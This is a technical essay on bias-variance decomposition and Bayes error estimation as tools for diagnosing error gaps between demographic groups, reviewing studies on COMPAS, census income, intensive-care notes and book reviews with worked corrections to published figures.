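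The measured bias is more accurately called the error rate of the main prediction. The measured net variance is more accurately called James's variance effect, which is the learner's error rate minus that of the main prediction. Retraining can therefore still estimate how much a group's error would fall if the learner always made its main prediction, even when the noise is unknown. Dividing the remaining error between bias and noise requires a separate estimate of the noise.

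Domingos assumed zero noise because the aim was to see how bias and variance changed with a learner's settings, not to find their absolute values.

### Domingos's experiments

In 2000, Domingos applied the procedure to 30 public datasets, on subjects ranging from mushrooms to heart disease, with 100 bootstrap sets for each. He averaged the results over all test examples, not separately for each group of people, but they show how often the usual advice about bias and variance works.

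Domingos varied the maximum depth of decision trees. According to the textbook account, deeper trees have less bias and more variance, so the error should be lowest at some intermediate depth. This happened in only 10 of the 30 datasets. In 14, the error was lowest with no limit on depth, and in the other 6 it was lowest with a single split.

Variance rose with tree depth in 26 datasets, but the variance on biased examples typically offset a large fraction of the harm from variance on unbiased ones. Bias usually fell steeply over the first few levels and then levelled off. In 5 datasets, though, it rose overall as the trees got deeper, so using a more flexible model does not reliably reduce even measured bias.

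Boosting the trees with AdaBoost lowered the error in 21 datasets and raised it in 3. On average it reduced net variance by 2.5 percentage points and bias by 0.6, but only the variance reduction was statistically significant. Boosting reduced the variance on unbiased examples by 3.0 points, but it also removed 0.5 points of the helpful variance on biased examples. Domingos suggests that a version of boosting that increased variance on biased examples might do better.

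In nearest-neighbour prediction, raising the number of neighbours from 1 to 21 increased the average bias by 4.9 points and reduced net variance by only 0.8 points. A single neighbour gave the lowest error on 13 datasets, and the largest number of neighbours did so on 11. Domingos notes that these results contradict Friedman's suggestion that very large numbers of neighbours should work well for classification.

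### Errors that all the bootstrap sets share

The small reduction in variance in the nearest-neighbour experiment is suspicious, because predictions from a single neighbour should vary a lot. Bootstrap estimates miss much of that variance. An applicant's nearest neighbour in the original training data appears in about 63% of the bootstrap sets, so the main prediction (the most frequent one) is almost always that neighbour's outcome, which is also what the model trained on the original data predicts.

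Suppose 80% of a large pool of similar applicants repay, and nothing in their records shows which ones. With fresh training data each time, the learner would predict "repay" 80% of the time. It would be unbiased, with a variance of 0.2 and an error rate of 0.32. Always predicting "repay" would lower the error rate to 0.20, so variance accounts for 0.12 of the original 0.32. In the bootstrap, however, each applicant's main prediction copies one particular neighbour, and 20% of these neighbours defaulted. The main predictions are therefore wrong about 32% of the time, as often as the retrained models, so the measured net variance is about zero.

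Domingos found that total error increased with more neighbours. That result still holds because it doesn't depend on how the procedure divides the error into bias and variance, but the division itself is much less trustworthy.

Anything an experiment holds fixed tends to be counted as bias. All the bootstrap sets come from the same records, so mistakes caused by which records the bank happened to collect can recur in most of the retrained models. If a group has only 40 members in the data, errors caused by too little data can look like errors caused by too simple a model. Dietterich and Kong avoided this problem by simulating 200 separate training sets. A researcher with plenty of real data can split it into separate training sets, but each one will be smaller.

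### How far retraining changes individual decisions

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) retrained models to measure how much a person's classification depends on the particular sample of training data. They used several of the most common datasets in fairness research and trained 101 bootstrap models on each of 10 random splits.

Cooper and colleagues consider the main prediction too fragile near ties, so they measure self-consistency instead. This is the probability that two retrained models agree about a person. With two classes and many models, it equals

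$$1-2V(x)\,\bigl(1-V(x)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if the models all agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. Unlike bias, it barely changes when a 51% majority becomes a 49% minority. The drawback is that it has no sign. Disagreement between models lowers the error on biased examples, so self-consistency alone can't explain an error gap.

Cooper and colleagues used the COMPAS records to train random forests, each of which takes a vote among many randomised decision trees. About half of the defendants in the test sets had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that the models split more evenly than about 82 to 18 on how to label them. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so whether a model labelled them as future reoffenders was close to random.

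Self-consistency varied greatly with the learner. Among non-white defendants, the share with a self-consistency below 0.75 was 23% for logistic regression, 54% for random forests and 62% for single decision trees. The learners' error rates were much closer, at 33%, 37% and 39%. Two learners can thus look similar in an ordinary evaluation but differ greatly in how much their decisions depend on the training sample.

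In COMPAS, self-consistency was almost the same for both racial groups. In the census income data, it was clearly lower for men. With random forests, 28% of men and 11% of women had a self-consistency below 0.75. Men also had the higher error rate, so variance might explain the error gap.

Another experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests otherwise. They replaced each of the 101 models with a vote among 51 retrained models, which removes much of the variance, and then combined the results. The ensemble made no prediction for people whose self-consistency was still below 0.75.

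| Census data | Single model: women | Single model: men | Gap | Ensemble: women | Ensemble: men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.8% | 19.1% | 11.3 | 7.5% | 18.9% | 11.4 |
| Decision tree | 10.8% | 23.1% | 12.3 | 6.6% | 17.5% | 10.9 |
| Random forest | 9.0% | 21.2% | 12.2 | 6.6% | 17.3% | 10.7 |

Voting reduced the trees' error by about four points for women and almost six for men, so the gap shrank by only 1.4 points. Even that figure probably overstates the reduction, because the ensemble left out 7% of the men and 3% of the women, and the people it left out are the hardest to classify. Most of the gap must therefore come from noise, from bias, or from variance that bootstrap sets share. A large difference in noise is plausible, since far more men than women earned over $50,000.

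### Gaps across retrained models

Retraining also shows how much a measured gap depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues trained 100,100 logistic regression models on COMPAS. The average error rate was 33.3% for non-white defendants and 33.2% for white ones, but individual models had gaps in both directions.

At the extremes of 1,010 random forests, one model misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, while another misclassified 35.2% of non-white defendants and 42.2% of white defendants. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have reported an error rate nine points higher for non-white defendants or seven points higher for white defendants.

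Cooper and colleagues attribute this spread mainly to variance among the trained models, but the choice of test set also contributes. The three random forests with the largest gaps against white defendants all came from the same split, out of 10, so they shared a test set. Some of the spread is therefore sampling error in the test set, which would be present even if every model were identical.

More retraining doesn't solve that problem. Cooper and colleagues trained just over a million random forests across 1,000 splits of a German credit dataset with only 690 usable records. The average error rate was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men. The women's rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across splits, about seven times the gap between the two averages.

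From results like these, Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets are "close-to-fair" once researchers account for variance. For COMPAS, this is true of the overall error rate but not of the false positive and false negative rates. The paper's tables list false positive rates of 14.7% and 12.6% for the two groups, but each group's listed false positive and false negative rates add up to its overall error rate, apart from rounding. The listed rates must therefore be shares of the whole group, whereas a false positive rate is a share of the people who did not reoffend. The paper also lists how often the models predicted reoffending, so readers can work out the base rates and convert the figures.

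| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| False positives, as a share of the group | 14.7% | 12.6% |
| False negatives, as a share of the group | 18.3% | 20.7% |
| Base rate | 49% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 53% |

The gaps are about 8 and 16 points, compared with 2.1 and 2.4 in the paper's tables, and they run in the same direction as those in the ProPublica report. They remain when variance is removed, since the same conversion for the ensembles gives gaps of about 7 and 18 points. One would expect this if the gaps come mostly from the different base rates.

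### Auditing a single trained model

Retraining takes time and requires access to the learner and its data, which an outside auditor may not have. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) proposes a method that needs only one model's predictions on a test set. The method also reports "bias" and "variance", but these terms have different meanings than in the unified decomposition.

The method starts from the residuals, which are the model's predictions minus the recorded outcomes. To check for differences by age, for example, it sorts the test examples by age, subtracts the overall mean residual from each residual and keeps a running total. The total stays near zero if the model errs in the same way at every age, but climbs and then falls back if the model overestimates for young people and underestimates for older ones. A fluctuation test determines whether the largest departure from zero is too big to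 be chance. A second test does the same with squared residuals, after removing any shift in the mean.

Debelak calls a shift in the mean residual a difference in bias and a shift in the residuals' spread a difference in variance. The method splits the test set where the shift is largest and repeats the search within each part, producing a tree of subgroups. It can also use a slower permutation test, which compares the groups' losses with those from random regroupings.

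In simulations with 500 examples, the fluctuation test identified 89% of the differences in mean alone and 83% of the differences in spread alone. When both differed, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 27% for the permutation test. It reported a difference in only 4% of the datasets that had none. Debelak generated the prediction errors directly from random distributions, without training a model. The simulations show that the method can recognise shifts in the mean and spread of prediction errors, but not that these shifts indicate what is wrong with a learner.

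In a more realistic experiment with census data, Debelak trained a random forest and then distorted its predictions by adding 0.35 for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. The permutation test and the fluctuation test both detected the two faults and correctly did not flag a meaningless control feature. The permutation test correctly classified the first fault as bias and the second as variance, but the fluctuation test classified each as "both". Debelak thinks the large sample made even minor differences significant. For age, the difference in spread may well be real, since few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, which makes their incomes easier to predict.

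That possibility is the main problem with using the method to choose a remedy. Suppose a model estimates the chance of repayment at 95% in one group and 80% in another, and both estimates are exactly right. The mean residual is zero in both groups, but the variance of the residuals is 0.0475 in the first and 0.16 in the second. With enough test examples, the method would report a difference in variance. Debelak writes that such a difference often indicates too little data or poor data for the subgroup. In this example, more records of the same kind would not reduce the difference, because it is all noise.

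The mean residual can also be misleading. A straight line fitted to a curve may be too high for half of a group and too low for the other half, so its mean residual is zero despite its statistical bias. Conversely, a model trained on an unlucky sample may overestimate for a whole group even though the learner is right on average. FairTree is a good way to find subgroups for whom a model performs differently, but its labels don't distinguish between the three explanations for an error gap.

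### Repeated answers from a language model

Retraining a large language model a hundred times would be extremely expensive. *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore keeps each model fixed and varies the random seed used to generate answers, collecting at least 30 answers to most questions. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU, it also varies the example questions in the prompt. In this setup, variance is the inconsistency between one model's answers, and bias is the error of its average answer.

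The effects of training stay fixed, so if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the error counts as bias, even if training on different data would have produced a model that answers correctly. A developer therefore can't use the paper's variance to tell whether more training data would help. The paper also assumes zero noise, so a wrong answer in the test's answer key would count as bias too.

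The experiments covered models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions tended to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Variance again accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

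Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy. For o4-mini, averaging several answers made the variance fall in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

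## Estimating the error that no model could avoid

Retraining can't separate noise from bias, because an ordinary dataset records only one outcome per person. If a hundred loan applicants had identical records, a bank could estimate the noise by counting how many repaid. But with dozens of features, almost every record is unique, and the bank can't tell from a single default whether the borrower was bound to default or merely unlucky.

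Suppose the bank has 5,000 loans, no two with the same record, and about half of the borrowers repaid. The features might determine repayment completely, but in a pattern so irregular that one borrower's record gives no clue to another's outcome. Or each repayment might have been a coin toss. The Bayes error is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but the 5,000 loans would look the same in both, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A larger sample would eventually include repeated records, but for every sample size there is a population varied enough that none would repeat.

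Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that, without some condition on the population, no estimator of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence, even if the only feature is a single whole number. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) reached the same conclusion for squared loss in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*.

Every method therefore needs an assumption, usually that people with similar features have similar chances of each outcome. One version is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast those chances can change with the features. Under it, *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) proves that the error of an estimate can shrink roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ examples, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

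### Nearest neighbours

The oldest approach uses the error rate of a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar person in the data. With unlimited data, that person has almost the same features, so the two outcomes are like two independent draws from the same distribution. Copying fails when they differ, which has probability $2N(x)(1-N(x))$. Write $R$ for the average of this probability and $E$ for the Bayes error. The curve $2N(1-N)$ bends downwards, so $R$ is at most $2E(1-E)$. No rule can beat the Bayes error, so $R$ is also at least $E$. Solving for $E$ gives the bound that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967:

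$$\tfrac12\left(1-\sqrt{1-2R}\right)\le E\le R.$$

*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) builds on the same idea of disagreement between two independent outcomes. For squared loss, the noise is the variance of the outcomes, which is exactly half the mean squared difference between them. In the earlier example of two pupils with identical survey answers and averages of 2 and 4, two random draws differ by 2 half the time, so the mean squared difference is 2 and the noise is 1.

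In 2018 Chen and colleagues used the Cover-Hart formula to estimate the noise for men and women in the census income data. Their nearest-neighbour rule was wrong about 19% of the men and 7% of the women. From these error rates, the formula gives lower bounds on the noise of 10.6% and 3.6%, which match the published 10% and 4% apart from rounding. The estimated intervals for the noise are 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Because these don't overlap, Chen and colleagues suggested that noise may contribute substantially to the error gap. Even if the intervals are taken at face value, though, the difference in noise could be anywhere from 3 to 15 percentage points.

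The formula also assumes a single neighbour, but Chen and colleagues took a vote among five. With unlimited data, the error of a five-neighbour vote is at most about 22% above the Bayes error, so the lower bounds could have been much tighter, at about 0.16 for men and 0.06 for women.

A more serious problem is that the formula holds only in the limit of unlimited data. The census dataset has 32,561 people and 105 features, so a person's five nearest neighbours may not be very similar to them. In the extreme case, the neighbours would be no more informative than random people of the same sex. Since 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes, the vote would misclassify 37% of the men and 11% of the women. The formula would then give intervals of 0.24 to 0.37 for men and 0.06 to 0.11 for women. These don't overlap either, but they would be the same even if the features determined income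 perfectly and the noise was zero. The real neighbours were clearly more informative than that, but part of the apparent difference in noise could still come from the difference in base rates.

A recent test suggests that this kind of overestimate is common. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated fictional cases from known rules, so they could calculate the Bayes error exactly. They applied nearest-neighbour bounds, with one and five neighbours, to data about company defaults and peer reviews. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated intervals often lay entirely above the true value, especially when the true value was low. The estimates improved only slowly as the sample grew. Removing the irrelevant features lowered the estimates for the most predictable cases, but those estimates were still too high. Because the size of the overestimate depends on the population, a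 researcher can't assume it will cancel when comparing two groups.

### Distances between classes

Noise can also be bounded by how much the two classes overlap. For each combination of features $x$, let $a(x)$ be the probability that a person has those features and a high income, and $b(x)$ the probability that they have those features and a low one. The optimal prediction is wrong with the smaller of these probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so

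$$E=\sum_x \min\{a(x),b(x)\}\le\sum_x\sqrt{a(x)\,b(x)}.$$

One upper bound on the unavoidable error is based on the Bhattacharyya distance. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the averages of the two classes relative to their spread. Chen and colleagues computed both bounds for the census data.

| Estimated Bayes error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
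| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

All three methods give higher figures for men, but the figures are inconsistent. The Bhattacharyya upper bound for men, 0.040, is well below the nearest-neighbour lower bound of 0.10, so at least one of them must be wrong. The Bhattacharyya figures look too low, since the census models in the previous section misclassified at least 17% of the men. The Bhattacharyya inequality is sound, but using it requires the full distribution of 105 features. A common shortcut is to assume normal distributions, which would be a poor fit for features that are mostly yes-or-no. The Mahalanobis bound, by contrast, is too high to be useful. For women it is 0.13, but predicting a low income for every woman is wrong only 10% of the time.

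*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares nearest-neighbour estimators with others based on divergences and densities, and gives guidelines for the minimum sample size based on the number of features. When comparing groups, the smallest group would need to meet that minimum, not just the dataset as a whole.

### Soft labels

Another approach uses soft labels instead of features. A soft label is the probability that a case belongs to the positive class. The noise for that case is the smaller of this probability and its complement, so a soft label of 0.8 gives a noise of 0.2. In 2023, Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed estimating the Bayes error by averaging the noise over all cases. With 1,000 exact soft labels, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.1 percentage points of the true value, however many features there are. A researcher can estimate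 the Bayes error for one group by averaging over its members.

Exact soft labels are rare, so researchers often ask several people to label each case and use the share who chose the positive class. With too few raters, the estimated noise is too low. A single rater always gives a share of 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero. With three raters, a case with noise $N$ splits them with probability $3N(1-N)$, and a split counts as noise of one third, so the average estimate is $N(1-N)$. If two groups had Bayes errors of 0.05 and 0.30, three raters per case would give about 0.05 and 0.21, and the difference between the groups would appear to be 0.16 instead of 0.25.

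The effect is large in real data too. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with emotions, averages 3.4 raters per comment. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) finds that the direct estimate of the dataset's error floor is 0.027. Correcting for the small number of raters raises it to 0.037, and another method gives an upper figure of 0.112.

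This underestimate quickly becomes small as raters are added. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of raters for clear-cut cases, but more slowly for cases near 50-50. For CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with about 50 labels per image, they showed that the underestimate is below 0.003, whereas earlier theory had allowed for an error of up to 0.557.

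However, the raters may not be judging the same thing as the people who assigned the original labels. In CIFAR-10H, the raters saw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels were based on larger versions. The shrunken images caused extra disagreement, so the estimated error floor was higher than an existing classifier's 0.05% error rate, which is impossible for a true floor.

Ushio and colleagues correct such distortions with isotonic calibration. They sort the cases by soft label, replace the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits one actual outcome per case, and then average the noise as before. The estimate converges on the true Bayes error if the original soft labels rank the cases correctly, even if the probabilities are wrong. When a researcher calibrates two groups together, the soft labels must rank the cases correctly across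 both groups. Soft labels that overstate women's risk relative to men's would fail this condition even if they ranked the cases correctly within each sex.

Good calibration alone doesn't ensure an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose half of all applicants repay and the features determine which ones. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, since half do repay, but the estimated Bayes error would be 0.5 when the true value is 0. The same overestimate occurs on a smaller scale whenever a model ignores useful information about a group, because its statistical bias for that group is then counted as noise.

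A model's soft labels can also change while its decisions stay the same. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature of 2, for instance, turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75, which raises the estimated noise from 0.10 to 0.25. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) derives an exact law for this shift.

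I think these methods suit images and text much better than loans or criminal records. Fifty people can label the same photograph, but a borrower repays or defaults only once. Fifty loan officers could predict whether that borrower will repay, but their disagreement needn't match the true uncertainty in the outcome.

### Learning-curve extrapolation

As a training set grows, variance fades away. Chen and colleagues therefore fit the error of each group $a$ with a curve of the form

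$$\gamma_a(n)=\alpha_a n^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The intercept $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

The intercept equals the Bayes error only if the learner has no lasting bias. In the earlier blood-test example, a model with a single cutoff misclassified 20% of one group even though there was no noise. That group's curve would level off at 0.20, and a researcher who mistook the intercept for noise would look for new measurements when adding a second cutoff would fix the error. Learners that become more flexible as the data grow can avoid this problem, but only if there is enough data for their bias to disappear.

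Even without lasting bias, the intercept is hard to estimate, because very different curves can fit the same results. For example, $0.15+3.16\,n^{-0.5}$ and $0.10+0.93\,n^{-0.264}$ both fall from about 25% at 1,000 examples to about 18% at 10,000, and they stay within about half a percentage point of each other in between. But the first levels off at 15% and the second at 10%.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a known noise floor for each of two groups. Each person had one feature, $X$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other. The outcome was $2X^2-2X+0.1$ plus a random term proportional to $X^2$. They trained random forests and other learners on 32 to 131,072 examples, and extrapolated the error curves from several sizes in that range. The extrapolations missed the true floors, which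 the paper gives as 0.0003 and 0.007 in mean squared error.

(The paper's description of this test contains a slip. It says the random term is $\varepsilon X^2$, where $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1. The noise is then the variance of $\varepsilon$ times the average of $X^4$, which is 3 in one group and 73 in the other, so the floors would be 3 and 73. The stated floors require a standard deviation of 0.01.)

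This small test is closer than most of the newer work to what is needed to diagnose error gaps between groups, because the unavoidable error is known separately for each group. Ushio et al. and Dai et al. evaluate their estimators on whole datasets, not by demographic group. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) extends soft-label methods to other performance measures, including the balanced error rate, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

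Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. They combine soft labels with group membership to estimate the lowest average error possible for any given limit on the difference between groups in true positive rates or in positive predictions. But for the census data, they report only the error for men and women combined. Averaging the noise within each sex would be easy, but the result would depend on their soft labels, which came from a logistic regression. If that model fitted one sex less well than the other, its bias would again look like noise.

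### Three sources of noise

Even an accurate estimate of a group's noise wouldn't show what causes it. At least three problems can make outcomes look unpredictable, and each has a different remedy.

The most familiar cause of unavoidable error is that the data leave out something that affects the outcome. In the fictional lending data of Dai and colleagues, a fixed rule decides whether a company defaults, based on its finances and a small random adjustment. When a model has all the relevant financial data, the Bayes error is 0.026. Hiding the company's cash reserves raises it to 0.108, and also hiding when its debts fall due raises it to 0.167. A lender missing both could remove most of the error by asking the company for them, but no further financial data would remove the 0.026 that comes from the random adjustment.

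Noise can also come from mistakes in recording the outcomes. Suppose clerks record a share $\nu$ of outcomes wrongly, at random. Unlike label bias, these random mistakes don't change the optimal prediction. A recorded outcome differs from that prediction if the true outcome differs from it or the clerk made a mistake, but not both, so the noise becomes $N+\nu-2N\nu$. If two groups both have true noise of 0.05, but clerks get 2% of one group's outcomes wrong and 10% of the other's, the measured noise is 0.068 and 0.14. This gap comes entirely from the recording mistakes, because the optimal predictions are equally accurate for both groups. New features wouldn't help here, but checking a sample of the records would.

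The remaining problem is that the features themselves may be badly measured. An exam score, for instance, is an imperfect measure of what a student knows. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved that an exam that is equally imprecise for all groups often affects them unequally, even with unlimited data and outcomes that depend on true knowledge in the same way for everyone.

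In their main example, the outcome equals a person's true value $z$, but the model sees only $z$ plus a measurement error with a variance of 1. The green group makes up two thirds of the population, and its true values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The orange group's have a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. (One sentence in the paper makes the orange group the larger one, but the paper's results are correct only if the green group is.) The best straight line through the data is

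$$\hat y=\tfrac{6}{11}+\tfrac{8}{11}x.$$

The line's slope is less than 1 because an unusually high measurement is partly due to luck, so the line pulls every prediction towards the population mean of 2. The orange group lies further from that mean, so the line underestimates it by 0.55 on average but overestimates the green group by only 0.27. The mean squared error is 0.90 for the orange group and 0.64 for the green group.

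Under the definitions of Chen and colleagues, noise accounts for 0.17 of this 0.26 gap and bias for the other 0.09. The optimal prediction may depend on group membership, so the noise levels are the errors of a separate line for each group, 0.50 and 0.33. The bias comes from fitting one line to both groups. The noise differs because the orange group's true values are more spread out, which makes them harder to recover from an imprecise measurement.

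If the model uses group membership by giving each group its own intercept, while keeping a common slope, the errors fall to 0.52 and 0.34. But two people with the same measurement then get predictions 1.8 apart because they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang show that this trade-off holds generally in their linear setting.

They also added measurement error to three real datasets. This increased the gap in squared error in data on crime rates in American communities, where the groups differed widely. In data on law school grades, it did not increase the error gap between men and women, whose features had similar means and variances. The error gap between white and non-white law students grew only when the model couldn't use race. White students made up 86% of that dataset, so a single line for both groups fitted them better.

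Collecting more people with the same imprecise measurements wouldn't reduce this noise, but measuring the same people again could. If the model used the average of two independent measurements for each person, the variance of the measurement error would fall to 0.5. The noise would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 in the orange group and from 0.33 to 0.25 in the green group, which would halve the difference between the groups without adding any new features.

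## Case studies of income, intensive care and book reviews

Khani and Liang knew what was wrong with their features because they had added the measurement errors themselves. With ordinary data, researchers have to infer the cause of an error gap. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2018 with census records, hospital notes and book reviews. They compared error rates between groups, retrained their models on more and more data, and searched for kinds of people with unusually large gaps. They didn't publish estimates of each group's bias and variance for any dataset, so their diagnoses rest on indirect evidence.

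### Income in the census data

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest on 80% of the 32,561 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They left out each person's sex and tested the forest on the other 20%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earned over $50,000 | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 0.388 ± 0.026 | 0.448 ± 0.064 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 ± 0.011 | 0.033 ± 0.008 |

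They report an error gap of 0.085 ± 0.069, with more errors for men. The rates in the table imply a larger gap of about 0.12, which Cooper and colleagues also found later with random forests. The margin looks wrong too. With a test set of about 6,500 people, the margin for the error gap should be about 0.016. The reported 0.069 is instead the margin the table implies for the gap in false negative rates. The gap in false negative rates is 0.060, which is smaller than its margin, so we can't distinguish it from zero using this test set alone.

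To see whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues retrained the forest on samples of different sizes and averaged the results over 50 trials. The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They extrapolated the learning curves and estimated that gaps of 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates would remain with unlimited data.

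The 40% fall supports the paper's practical advice to be wary of trading accuracy for equal errors when a model was trained on little data. It doesn't show that variance caused the gap, since a forest can also become less biased as its training set grows. The forest was also tuned only once, on the whole dataset, so the forests trained on 1,000 people had settings chosen for a much larger sample.

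More data do not seem to reduce the gap in false positive rates, which is 0.078 on the full dataset. Base rates account for most of the gap. About 70% of the men and 65% of the women whom the forest labelled as high earners actually were. If the figure for women had also been 70%, with the same false negative rate, Chouldechova's formula would give them a false positive rate of 0.026, even further from the men's 0.111. The remaining gap is therefore poor evidence that the census features describe one sex less well.

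To find where the gap in false negatives was largest, Chen and colleagues then split the records at the average value of one feature at a time and compared men and women on each side. Among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample, the forest missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the features may explain more of the variation in pay among male managers than among female managers, in which case finer job categories could help.

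But a group can have a higher false negative rate than another and still be easier to predict. If managers were equally common in both sexes, the published base rates imply that roughly 60% of male managers and 20% of female managers earned over $50,000. Suppose the features carried no further information about these managers' incomes. The optimal prediction would then be "high" for every male manager and "low" for every female one. The false negative rate would be 0 for men and 1 for women, but the error rate would be 40% for men and 20% for women. To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues would have needed to compare the noise among male and female managers, which they didn't estimate.

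### Deaths in intensive care

The intensive-care study used notes that staff at a Boston hospital wrote during the first 48 hours of each patient's stay. Of the 25,879 adult patients, 13.8% died in the hospital. Chen and colleagues turned the notes into weighted frequencies of the 10,000 most common words and used logistic regression to estimate each patient's risk of death. The model's AUC was 0.81, so if one patient who died and one who survived were picked at random, there was an 81% chance that the model had estimated a higher risk for the one who died.

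The intensive care study compared five self-reported ethnic groups, using a version of zero-one loss that depends on the estimated probability. For example, predicting a 30% risk of death for a patient who survives gives a loss of 0.3. The loss was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for patients in the group "Other".

A shortage of data can't be the main reason for this, because there were only 832 Hispanic patients and 18,377 White ones. Death rates, which were 10.3% for Hispanic patients and 18.4% for "Other", are a more likely reason. A model that used only these rates would have losses of 0.18 and 0.30. But death rates can't explain everything, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, Black patients had a very different loss from Hispanic patients despite a similar death rate of 10.9%.

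To find out which patients the gaps came from, Chen and colleagues used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each note as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Researchers don't specify the topics in advance. The method fits 50 topics that would make the observed combinations of words likely, and people then interpret the results. One topic's leading words were "mass", "cancer", "metastatic", "lung" and "tumor", so Chen and colleagues took it to represent cancer patients.

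Most notes contain several topics, so patients don't fall neatly into clusters. If $q_{ic}$ is the share of topic $c$ in patient $i$'s notes, the error rate for group $a$ on that topic is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in a}q_{ic}\,\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\neq y_i]}{\sum_{i\in a}q_{ic}},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the model's prediction $\hat y_i$ was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose cancer makes up 60%, 30% and 10% of three patients' notes, and the model is wrong only about the first patient. The error rate on the cancer topic is then 60%.

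These are the results, in percent, for three of the five topics on which the groups' error rates varied most.

| Leading words | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass, cancer, metastatic | 21.6 | 25.4 | 12.3 | 30.2 | 18.5 |
| hospital, lymphoma | 34.3 | 13.6 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 26.0 |
| artery, carotid, aneurysm | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 20.4 | 10.0 |

The range from 12% to 30% on the cancer topic became one of the paper's main findings. But on the lymphoma topic, which also concerns cancer, Hispanic patients had the highest error rate instead of the lowest, and Black patients had the lowest. Small numbers of patients could easily produce such a reversal. If all the topics were equally common, the notes of the 832 Hispanic patients would contain only about 17 patients' worth of text on each. Chen and colleagues repeated the random split 50 times, but that doesn't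 add patients. They also picked out these topics because their error rates varied so much, and some of 50 topics will vary a lot by chance.

"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" found that adding training data did not reduce errors on the cancer topic for every group. It concluded that more data would not help these patients and recommended collecting more features, such as laboratory results and more detailed histories.

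But the flat learning curve could reflect statistical bias rather than noise. A logistic regression on word frequencies can't easily distinguish "no sign of metastatic cancer" from "sign of metastatic cancer, no pain", and more notes wouldn't change that. The test also added patients of all kinds, and a training set of 20,000 would contain only about 400 patients' worth of text on an average topic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how adding several thousand cancer patients would affect the error.

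Chen and colleagues didn't test their recommendation, but one of them studied missing information six years later in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024), which used data from 134,513 participants in an American health research programme. The medical records of people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were less reliable. Adding self-reported conditions raised the model's sensitivity by 11.2 percentage points for people with poorer access to care. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, so this figure alone doesn't show that the total number of errors fell. In this study, at least, the researchers had independent evidence that one group's features were worse before they tried to improve them.

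### Ratings of books by men and women

For their third study, Chen and colleagues predicted the star ratings in 13,244 Goodreads reviews from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.224 on reviews of men's books and 0.358 on reviews of women's books. Base rates don't obviously explain the gap, since the average rating was about 4.09 stars for both groups.

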